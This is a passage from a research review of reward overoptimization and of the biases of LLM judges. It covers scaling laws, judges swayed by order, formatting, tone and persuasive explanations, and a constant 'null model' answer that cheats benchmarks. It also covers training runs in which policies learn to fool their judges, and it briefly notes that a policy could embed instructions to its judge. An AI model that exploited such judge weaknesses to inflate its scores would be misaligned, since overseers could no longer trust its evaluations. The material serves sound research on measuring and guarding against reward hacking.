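The judge's score correlates at 0.88 with true quality over the policy's ordinary outputs. Best-of-4 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, mainly by choosing A over B. But each additional sample is another chance for C to appear, and C always gets the highest score. Average quality falls to 0.76 at n = 16 and to 0.47 at n = 100, well below the original 0.74, while the average score rises from 0.55 to 0.64. A developer who checked the judge on 30 ordinary outputs would have a better than even chance of not seeing C. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in large models, where strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

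### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy optimization, but human labels cost too much for them to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and optimized a policy against each. Because the gold model could score any output without human labels, they could track the gold score through an entire run.

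With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means faster improvement at first, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance.

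With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. It falls back to zero at 16 nats, which would take some 24 million samples, so a developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or three loses very little. Overshooting does more harm in reinforcement learning. The gain there returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, and without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run that peaks at step 100 would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 270. This conversion is rough because the growth of KL depends on the training settings.

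Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

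The decline rules out the simple normal model, in which quality can only rise. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs drifting away from the kind the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is a dependence between error and quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavy-tailed errors. The drift and dependence explanations are compatible, since a reward model that overrates padding makes its largest errors on outputs that are getting worse.

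A decline of this kind doesn't require a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The formula for reinforcement learning fit well, although a quadratic in d fit about equally well. With loose limits on KL, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest barely declined when trained with IPO.

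Their explanation is that preference data contain no information about most possible answers. Suppose A is preferred to B in one comparison and B to A in another, and a third answer, C, never appears in the data. Under DPO's training objective, a policy that always writes C scores as well as one that splits evenly between A and B. In a small simulation, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

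### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The intuition comes from picking the best of many random draws. If response quality is normally distributed, the best of N responses is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any given prompt. A policy can't do better than choose the best of these, because the data contain no information about the others. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can also be only about as selective as if it were choosing among e^K candidates, so the smaller of these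 two limits determines how much it can improve.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. It supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each trained model, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score. With the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, but √log M fit significantly better for the two larger models when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

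A developer should stop optimizing when K is close to log(pM). Stopping earlier misses some of the available improvement, and beyond that point the policy begins to optimize against guesses. Each doubling of the comparisons raises the stopping point by 0.69 nats, which allows twice as many samples in best-of-n. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the predicted gain by only about 40%.

The formula describes the best result the data allow and doesn't predict how fast quality falls beyond it. In the proof, the ideal reward model assigns an average score to any response it has no information about, so it never misleads the policy. Real reward models extrapolate and can overrate unfamiliar responses. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning. They didn't train a policy or use human preferences.

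*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the idea of a limited budget with a more general theorem called Goldilocks' Law. Even a proxy that carries little information about the true goal can be useful if the agent optimizing it is constrained enough. Without such constraints, a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carried an astronomical amount of information.

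### The largest possible gap

When every answer is either right or wrong, simple accounting limits how far a judge can be from the truth. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The share of answers that the judge accepts is the same weighted sum as in the misclassification correction, a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f. Subtracting the true accuracy a gives Zhou's identity:

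gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a, or 40 points for a policy that is right 60% of the time. In Zhou's main experiment on grade-school mathematics, training brought the gap to within 6 points of its maximum.

Selection alone can push the gap to its ceiling. Suppose a policy is right half the time on every prompt, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With four samples, at least one passes in 98% of cases, and 69% of the answers that pass are right. With more samples, the judged pass rate approaches 100% while accuracy stays at 69%, so the gap approaches 31 points, or 1 − a. This happens even though the judge is unchanged, because selection keeps the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

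The same calculation works for win rates, with a true win in place of a correct answer. A system whose true win rate is 50% could have a judged win rate as high as 100%, so the bound is too loose to be much use in the range where most comparisons take place. It is more useful for tasks on which the policy is already accurate, provided that accuracy doesn't fall during training. The bound also doesn't show how fast the judged rate separates from the true rate, because that depends on how quickly optimization raises f.

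### Where prompted judges differ

Most of these results concern trained reward models, which produce a continuous score and learn from a known set of comparisons. A prompted judge, a general language model with grading instructions, often gives a whole-number score or a yes-or-no answer. Many outputs then tie for the top score, and best-of-n picks among them at random. With a yes-or-no judge that accepts 65% of outputs, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.43 nats, even when the formula gives a higher value for n.

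A prompted judge also has no M. Its makers trained it on text for many purposes, and nobody can count how many comparisons that training was worth for a particular task, so log(pM) can't give a stopping point. The distance d is less informative too. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward models learned from the initial policy's outputs, so as a policy moved away from its starting point, it also moved away from their training data. A prompted judge may handle very different text well, yet misjudge a phrase that the policy used before training. There is little reason to expect the α and β of a small reward model to carry over to a prompted judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting one universal law to experiments with different tasks, evaluators and measures.

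The independence assumption is probably the least realistic. In the normal model, each output gets a fresh random error, so the policy can't learn from being overrated on one prompt how to be overrated on the next. But a prompted judge's errors often come from recognizable features of the text, and Zhou found that judges from different model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to produce such a feature on a few prompts and then use it on all of them, so the share of the gain that comes from exploiting the judge's errors would grow during training.

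Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. If the judge is a prompted model, such a policy could also put instructions to the judge in the output being graded, because the judge takes its instructions in ordinary language.

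## Tests of judges on fixed outputs

Without training a model, researchers can look for text features that mislead a judge. They take pairs of answers, change one thing in each pair that shouldn't affect which answer is better, and count how often the judge's verdict changes.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran a broad test of this kind in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* From 972 pairs of answers, each with the better one labeled, they made 13,251 altered prompts. Some alterations padded one answer, added a fake citation to it or rewrote it in an emotional tone. Others swapped the order of the answers or added a claim that most people prefer one of them. Five of the judges were 2026 models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o represented the judges of 2024.

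A judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract those changes:

excess = (share of verdicts that change after the alteration) − (share that change on a plain repeat).

If 26 of 100 verdicts change after the alteration and 10 change when the judge sees the same input again, the excess is 16 per 100. The alteration's true effect could be about 20 per 100, because random changes sometimes undo a change that the alteration caused.

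| Alteration (excess per 100 verdicts) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |

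A policy can't exploit every large effect in this table. The 2026 judges strongly penalize answers that contain fake citations. Adding one to the worse answer lowers that answer's share of the verdicts by 14 to 36 percentage points, so a policy that learned to invent sources would lose comparisons. A policy has no control over the baseline's answers, so it can gain only by adding features the judge rewards or dropping features the judge punishes.

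Counting changed verdicts can also miss smaller effects. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer instead of a written explanation. For changes in order, tone, citations and claimed popularity, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict, about as often as the verdict itself changed. If a developer uses the probability as a training reward, the policy also gains reward from those shifts.

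The method depends on the alteration leaving quality unchanged, because otherwise a changed verdict may be correct. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used human raters to check this and found no measurable difference in quality after a language model rewrote the answers to be longer, more emotional or more authoritative.

### Presentation order

Position bias was one of the first problems researchers noticed in model judges. Newer models appear nearly free of it in the test shown in the table, where most pairs differ in quality, but judges are much less stable when two answers are nearly equal.

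In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and adjusted the summaries to about the same length. Four judges then had to choose one summary from each pair, with each pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent judge, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the least consistent.

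The preferred position depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favored the summary next to the article. Moving the article from below the summaries to above them reversed the preference of three of the four judges. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't find a difference in quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports this with pairs that have a correct answer. Four judges agreed with the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, but on only 47% to 51% of the others, which is no better than guessing.

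This may explain why Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks the first of two equally good answers 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 changes only about 3 in 100 verdicts in the table. The models also differ. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 68 and 38 pairs, respectively.

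Some published estimates of judges' inconsistency are too high because of how researchers read the verdict. To save money, an evaluator can look at the probabilities of the judge's first word instead of letting it write a full reply. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have started its reply with a verdict. Reading the first-word probabilities gave inconsistent verdicts on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its reply.

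A policy can't exploit position bias if the evaluator shows every pair in both orders, because the policy doesn't choose where its answer appears. Verdicts that depend on position are still a weakness, because if the judge has no real preference between two answers, a small change in style may decide the comparison.

### Length and the AlpacaEval correction

Early judges often preferred longer answers, probably because longer answers contain more information on average and people tend to prefer them too. In the experiment with *Guardian* summaries, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths, and 57% afterwards. The adjustment reduced the average winner's extra length from 13 or 14 words to about one. Some of the 17-point drop may reflect real quality rather than bias, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

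*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effects of padding and content separately. For 50 questions, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no added substance. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was instead a truncated version of a complete one, each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

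The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test have moved further in the direction of Claude Sonnet 4. Padding the worse answer barely helped it, while padding the better answer cut the judges' median accuracy from 97% to 85%. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, but a reader might also prefer a concise answer to a padded one. A policy trained against one of these judges is unlikely to score higher by making every answer longer.

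The length correction in AlpacaEval dates from when GPT-4 Turbo was the standard judge. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences for each evaluated model m against the baseline b:

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second, ΔL is how much longer the evaluated model's answer is on instruction x, s is the standard deviation of that difference over all instructions, and φ measures how much the judge rewards length. The tanh function levels off, so doubling a very long answer adds little to this term. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities over the 805 instructions.

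Suppose the general difference is 0.2, φ is 0.6, and the instruction term is zero. If the evaluated model's answer is longer by exactly s, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.46, so the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.46 = 0.66 and the predicted chance of a win is 66%. Without the length term, it is 55%.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made the score harder to change with a simple instruction. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be brief cut its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9% without the correction, but only to 41.9% with it.

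But like other corrections based only on the judge's verdicts, this one can remove real quality as if it were length bias when better answers tend to be longer. It also doesn't adjust for any feature that doesn't vary with length. A policy that opens every answer with a confident summary will have a higher θ, and the corrected win rate will include the full benefit. Removing one bias can also increase the effect of another. After Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths of their summaries, presentation order decided up to half of the comparisons.

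### Formatting and tone

Formatting affected Soumik's judges more than length did. He paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 in Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 in Llama 3.3-70B and only 0.10 in GPT-4o. Answer order can't explain these numbers, because the judges saw each version in both positions.

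People may like formatting too, so Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four strongly biased judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The most extreme judges are clearly biased, but with 30 pairs the margin of error on the human figure is about 18 points, so the mildest of the four could be close to human taste.

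A policy could easily exploit a judge's bias toward formatting, because it already uses headings and lists in some answers and needs no new skill to use them in all of them. The judge may have this bias because well-organized answers were often better in its training data.

Emotional tone produced the highest numbers in the table above. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. Rewriting the worse answer barely changed accuracy, so the judges were scoring emotional answers lower. The drop is probably not all bias. Both answers in these pairs reach the correct result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful version may lose that advantage, and Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check the rewrites.

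A confident tone seems to help an answer win. The 2026 study *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested judges on pairs in which one answer was phrased more assertively. The assertive phrasing shifted the probability of a win by 4 to 11 percentage points under the basic judging protocol, and by 8 to 14 points when the judge reasoned step by step. Another protocol reduced the shift to 2 points or less, so the effect depends heavily on how the evaluator prompts the judge.

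Persuasive wording can raise scores even in mathematics, where tone is irrelevant. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases to otherwise identical solutions, using seven rhetorical techniques that included flattery, pity and appeals to authority. On six mathematics benchmarks, the phrases raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average. Combining techniques increased the effect, and warning the judge did not remove it.

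### A judge's own answers and those of its relatives

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Researchers have accounted for this in different ways, and their results differ on how common self-preference is.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor their own answers over others of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often each judge chose its own answer both times, then subtracted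 how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to zero. Stronger models were no more impartial than weaker ones.

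A score near zero can be misleading, because the judge may have hardly any consistent preference to measure. Llama 3.2-3B chose the same answer in both orders in fewer than 1% of pairs, whether or not one of the answers was its own. If LongCat's answers have a feature that LongCat would favor in anyone's writing, such as heavy formatting, the baseline can't remove that effect, and the method counts it as self-preference. The definition of equal quality also depends on two other model judges. Human experts agreed with it on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

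Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge avoids some of these problems. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. All eight then ranked the anonymous answers to each question. Every judge, including two Claude models, favored its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The preference persisted without a rubric and weakened slightly when the judges could see which model had written each answer.

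The 1.22 figure is slightly too high as a measure of self-promotion. A judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven down, which lowers the ranks those answers get from outside judges. If all eight judges do this equally, the actual promotion is seven eighths of the measured difference, or about 1.07 places.

Even without favoritism, a judge can approve of its own wrong answers because it repeats the same mistake when judging. A model that is wrong about a drug's dosage, for example, will probably write the wrong dose and then accept it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the self-preference of strong models was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge answered badly.

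Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether a judge that favors its own wrong answers favors another model's wrong answers just as much. Only 51% of the examples of self-preference from earlier work remained statistically significant after this comparison, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total effect. A judge's difficulty with the question therefore explains many of the weak cases but few of the strong ones.

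Judges can also favor models that are related to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older open model families and did not let any judge rate its own answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three judges on the same answers. The bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have misleadingly put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

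Judges probably favor answers from their own model family because the wording is more familiar. Language models assign a probability to every word they read, and a typical word in a same-family answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one in another family's answer. When Awuni and colleagues included this in their regression, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias among GPT and Claude judges but not among Llama and Mistral judges, which is consistent with Llama having the smallest bias of the four families here.

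A judge can favor a model that doesn't share its origins. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge favored "student" models trained on text from a relative of the judge. The average score for this bias was 19.3% when the model that wrote the training text had inherited the judge's preferences through its own training and reused the instructions from that training. It was 8.9% when that model came from the judge's own series and 2.8% when it came from another series in the same family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them in which questions they got right and wrong. Leaving the judge's own model off a leaderboard therefore doesn't remove the bias. A policy trained on text from a relative of the judge could have an advantage before it begins to optimize for the judge's verdicts.

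### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

The most important errors for judge exploitation are wrong answers that a judge accepts. *SLMJury* (2026) found that these made up 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges, and the rest were correct answers that the judges rejected.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an explanation affects whether judges accept a wrong answer. Fourteen judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, which was wrong in 96 cases and correct in 84. The answer stayed the same while the explanation changed. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers on average. They accepted 70.3% with an ordinary justification and 71.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective, at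 70.1%.

An explanation made judges more likely to accept an answer only if it supported that answer. Generic text that had the form of an explanation but no relevant content made them slightly less likely to accept it, and reasoning copied from another question made them much less likely to. A judge even accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had first labeled definitely incorrect once they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with the generic text.

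Explanations also made the judges accept more correct answers. Cai and colleagues therefore separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept:

ability = z(R_wrong) − z(R_right)

threshold = ½ × [z(R_wrong) + z(R_right)].

R_wrong and R_right are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A judge with a lower threshold accepts answers more easily. Explanations lowered the average threshold by 0.39 to 0.45 but did not clearly change ability. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the drop in threshold.

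A lower threshold still widens the gap between judged and true quality. If a policy is right half the time, a judge with the average error rates from this experiment accepts 67% of its answers without explanations. With step-by-step reasoning, the judge accepts 80%, because it passes more wrong answers and rejects fewer right ones. The gap between the acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy therefore grows from 17 to 30 points.

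Judges differed widely around these averages. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 20 points for the open models, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters. It rose by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and fell for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The task may also make the explanation more persuasive, since a judge that reads an image poorly has little to check the text against.

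On text questions, recent judges are good at detecting visibly flawed reasoning. When Lukassen and colleagues put a flaw into the reasoning of the better answer, the 2026 judges failed to react in only 2 to 10 of 100 cases beyond chance, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A coherent argument for a wrong answer is harder to catch than a flawed argument for a right one, and optimizing a policy for acceptance favors the coherent argument.

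### Worst-case tests

These experiments all use ordinary text, but other researchers have deliberately searched for outputs that a judge overrates as much as possible. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same response to every question and so answers none of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Its uncorrected win rate was 76.9%. The constant response also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, although the researchers had developed it without using the benchmarks' questions.

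The length correction made the result worse because it raised the win rate of the constant answer, which was short. Constant answers that only tried to persuade the judge, through flattery or claims of quality, won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful answer confused the judge about what it was comparing, and tests of length or tone wouldn't reveal this type of failure.

The judge in that experiment was a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so 86.5% shouldn't be taken as the win rate against a current judge. The answer benefited from GPT-4's preference for the first of two outputs, a bias mostly absent from the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. A person would also immediately notice how strange the answer is, and an automatic check for improbable text can catch many attacks of this type.

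The experiment proves that a judged win rate can be very high when true quality is zero. It doesn't show whether a policy would discover such an answer in ordinary training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes. If the policy would write a particular text once in a billion attempts, training will almost certainly never sample it, and a policy that came to write only that text would have a KL divergence of about 21 nats from its starting point. Adding headings or sounding more confident, by contrast, requires only a small change to what the policy already does. A worst-case test can therefore find a judge's largest error but miss the one that training will exploit.

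Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary optimization in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to write an opening text for each question and left the answering model unchanged. The only reward was the score that a judge, Command R+, gave to the final answer. On MT-Bench, the learned openings raised the average score from 7.29 to 7.93 for Command R7B, from 7.83 to 8.18 for Command R, and from 8.06 to 8.22 for Llama 3.1 70B.

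Simpler tricks were less effective. For Command R7B, the score was 7.31 with padded answers, 7.32 with a claim that most people liked the answers, and 7.40 with a fake source. For Llama, all three tricks lowered the score. The openings also worked with answering models and judges not used in the training.

The opening texts could have raised scores by improving the answers, but accuracy (45.9% against 44.2%) and expert ratings barely changed, which suggests that much of the increase came from the judge's errors. The answers contained no unusual text for a filter to detect, and human evaluators rarely flagged them. Unlike the constant answer, these openings came from the kind of training developers use to improve a model, with a judge's score as the reward. Comparing scores before and after training can't show at which step the judge's score began to separate from accuracy.

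## Training experiments where the right answer is known

Finding out when a judge's score separates from true quality requires measuring both throughout training. Math problems make this easy because a program can compare each of the policy's final answers with an answer key that the judge never sees. This check distinguishes real gains from exploitation of the judge.

Most of these experiments use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that take a few lines of arithmetic. The answer key could supply the reward, but researchers withhold it and use a model judge to imitate tasks that have no key. They can then repeat the training with the key as the reward to see how much the policy could have learned. The key is used to check only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets full credit. The program that compares answers with the key can also misread an answer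 in an unexpected format.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both policy and judge in the experiment where the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and judged them without the answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected for the same problem. Zhou ran the experiment three times with different random seeds and tested the trained models on 1,319 new problems. The model's thinking mode was off, and it returned only a final answer and a short trace.

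The same model writes and judges, so training could have raised the pass rate just by making the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the new answers. On a subset of 128 problems, that judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. In the same test, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

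Zhou then replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy didn't improve. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation. But even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only 3 points, so little real improvement was possible in such a short run, and one would expect a flat accuracy curve from almost any reward.

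Among judges that had no part in the training, Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of the trained policy's wrong answers, up from 76% before training, and Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose only from 48% to 57%, and it accepted a smaller share of correct answers (65%, down from 75%). A second judge from another family would therefore have revealed some of the exploitation, but much less than the answer key did.

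Whether exploitation happens can depend on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. The pass rate didn't rise in the other two runs, so a developer who trained once and saw no exploitation could easily have been lucky. Answer length wasn't a consistent sign of exploitation either. Answers got longer in the three exploited Gemma runs, but in the Qwen runs the wrong answers that the judge accepted got shorter.

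The effect can also occur without training and without suppressing the model's reasoning. In a best-of-n test, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally and wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, with hidden unit tests as the gold measure. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points above the true pass rate. When Zhou kept the judge's top-rated program of the 16, the difference grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the difference was 38 points. Changing the wording of the judge's instructions had an even larger effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which underestimated the pass rate by 11 points with a strict prompt and overestimated it by 72 with a lenient one.

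The gap was much smaller when the policy was usually right, partly because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With normal reasoning on a variant of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after self-play was 9 points, though Zhou ran this only once. The judge was still far from reliable, accepting 54% of the wrong answers after self-play. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy was right 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also saw exploitation only on problems that the policy mostly failed.

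Each of Zhou's rounds had up to 96 training steps, and the measurements came between rounds. These measurements show that a policy can learn to mislead its judge within a few hundred steps, but not when it began to do so.

### Counting the steps

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the gap between judged and real quality at every training step. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of new GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning. Wang trained them with GRPO in 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each. The runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty, and each step used 8 answers to each of 8 problems. The judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

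Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept at the start, so the raw false-positive rate would make a lenient judge look exploited before training began. Wang first set an acceptance threshold for each pair so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The fooled fraction then measures how far the false-positive rate has moved from its starting value, FPR₀, toward 1:

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

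The Qwen2.5-3B judge initially accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. At a fooled fraction of 0.3, it accepts about 49% of them. In the table below, onset is the first step at which the fooled fraction was at least 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows, averaged over runs. The second column is the judge's AUC before training, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

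| Policy and judge | Judge's AUC | Onset (step) | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5B policy (starts at 0.33)** | | | | |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
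| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| **1.5B policy (starts at 0.61)** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
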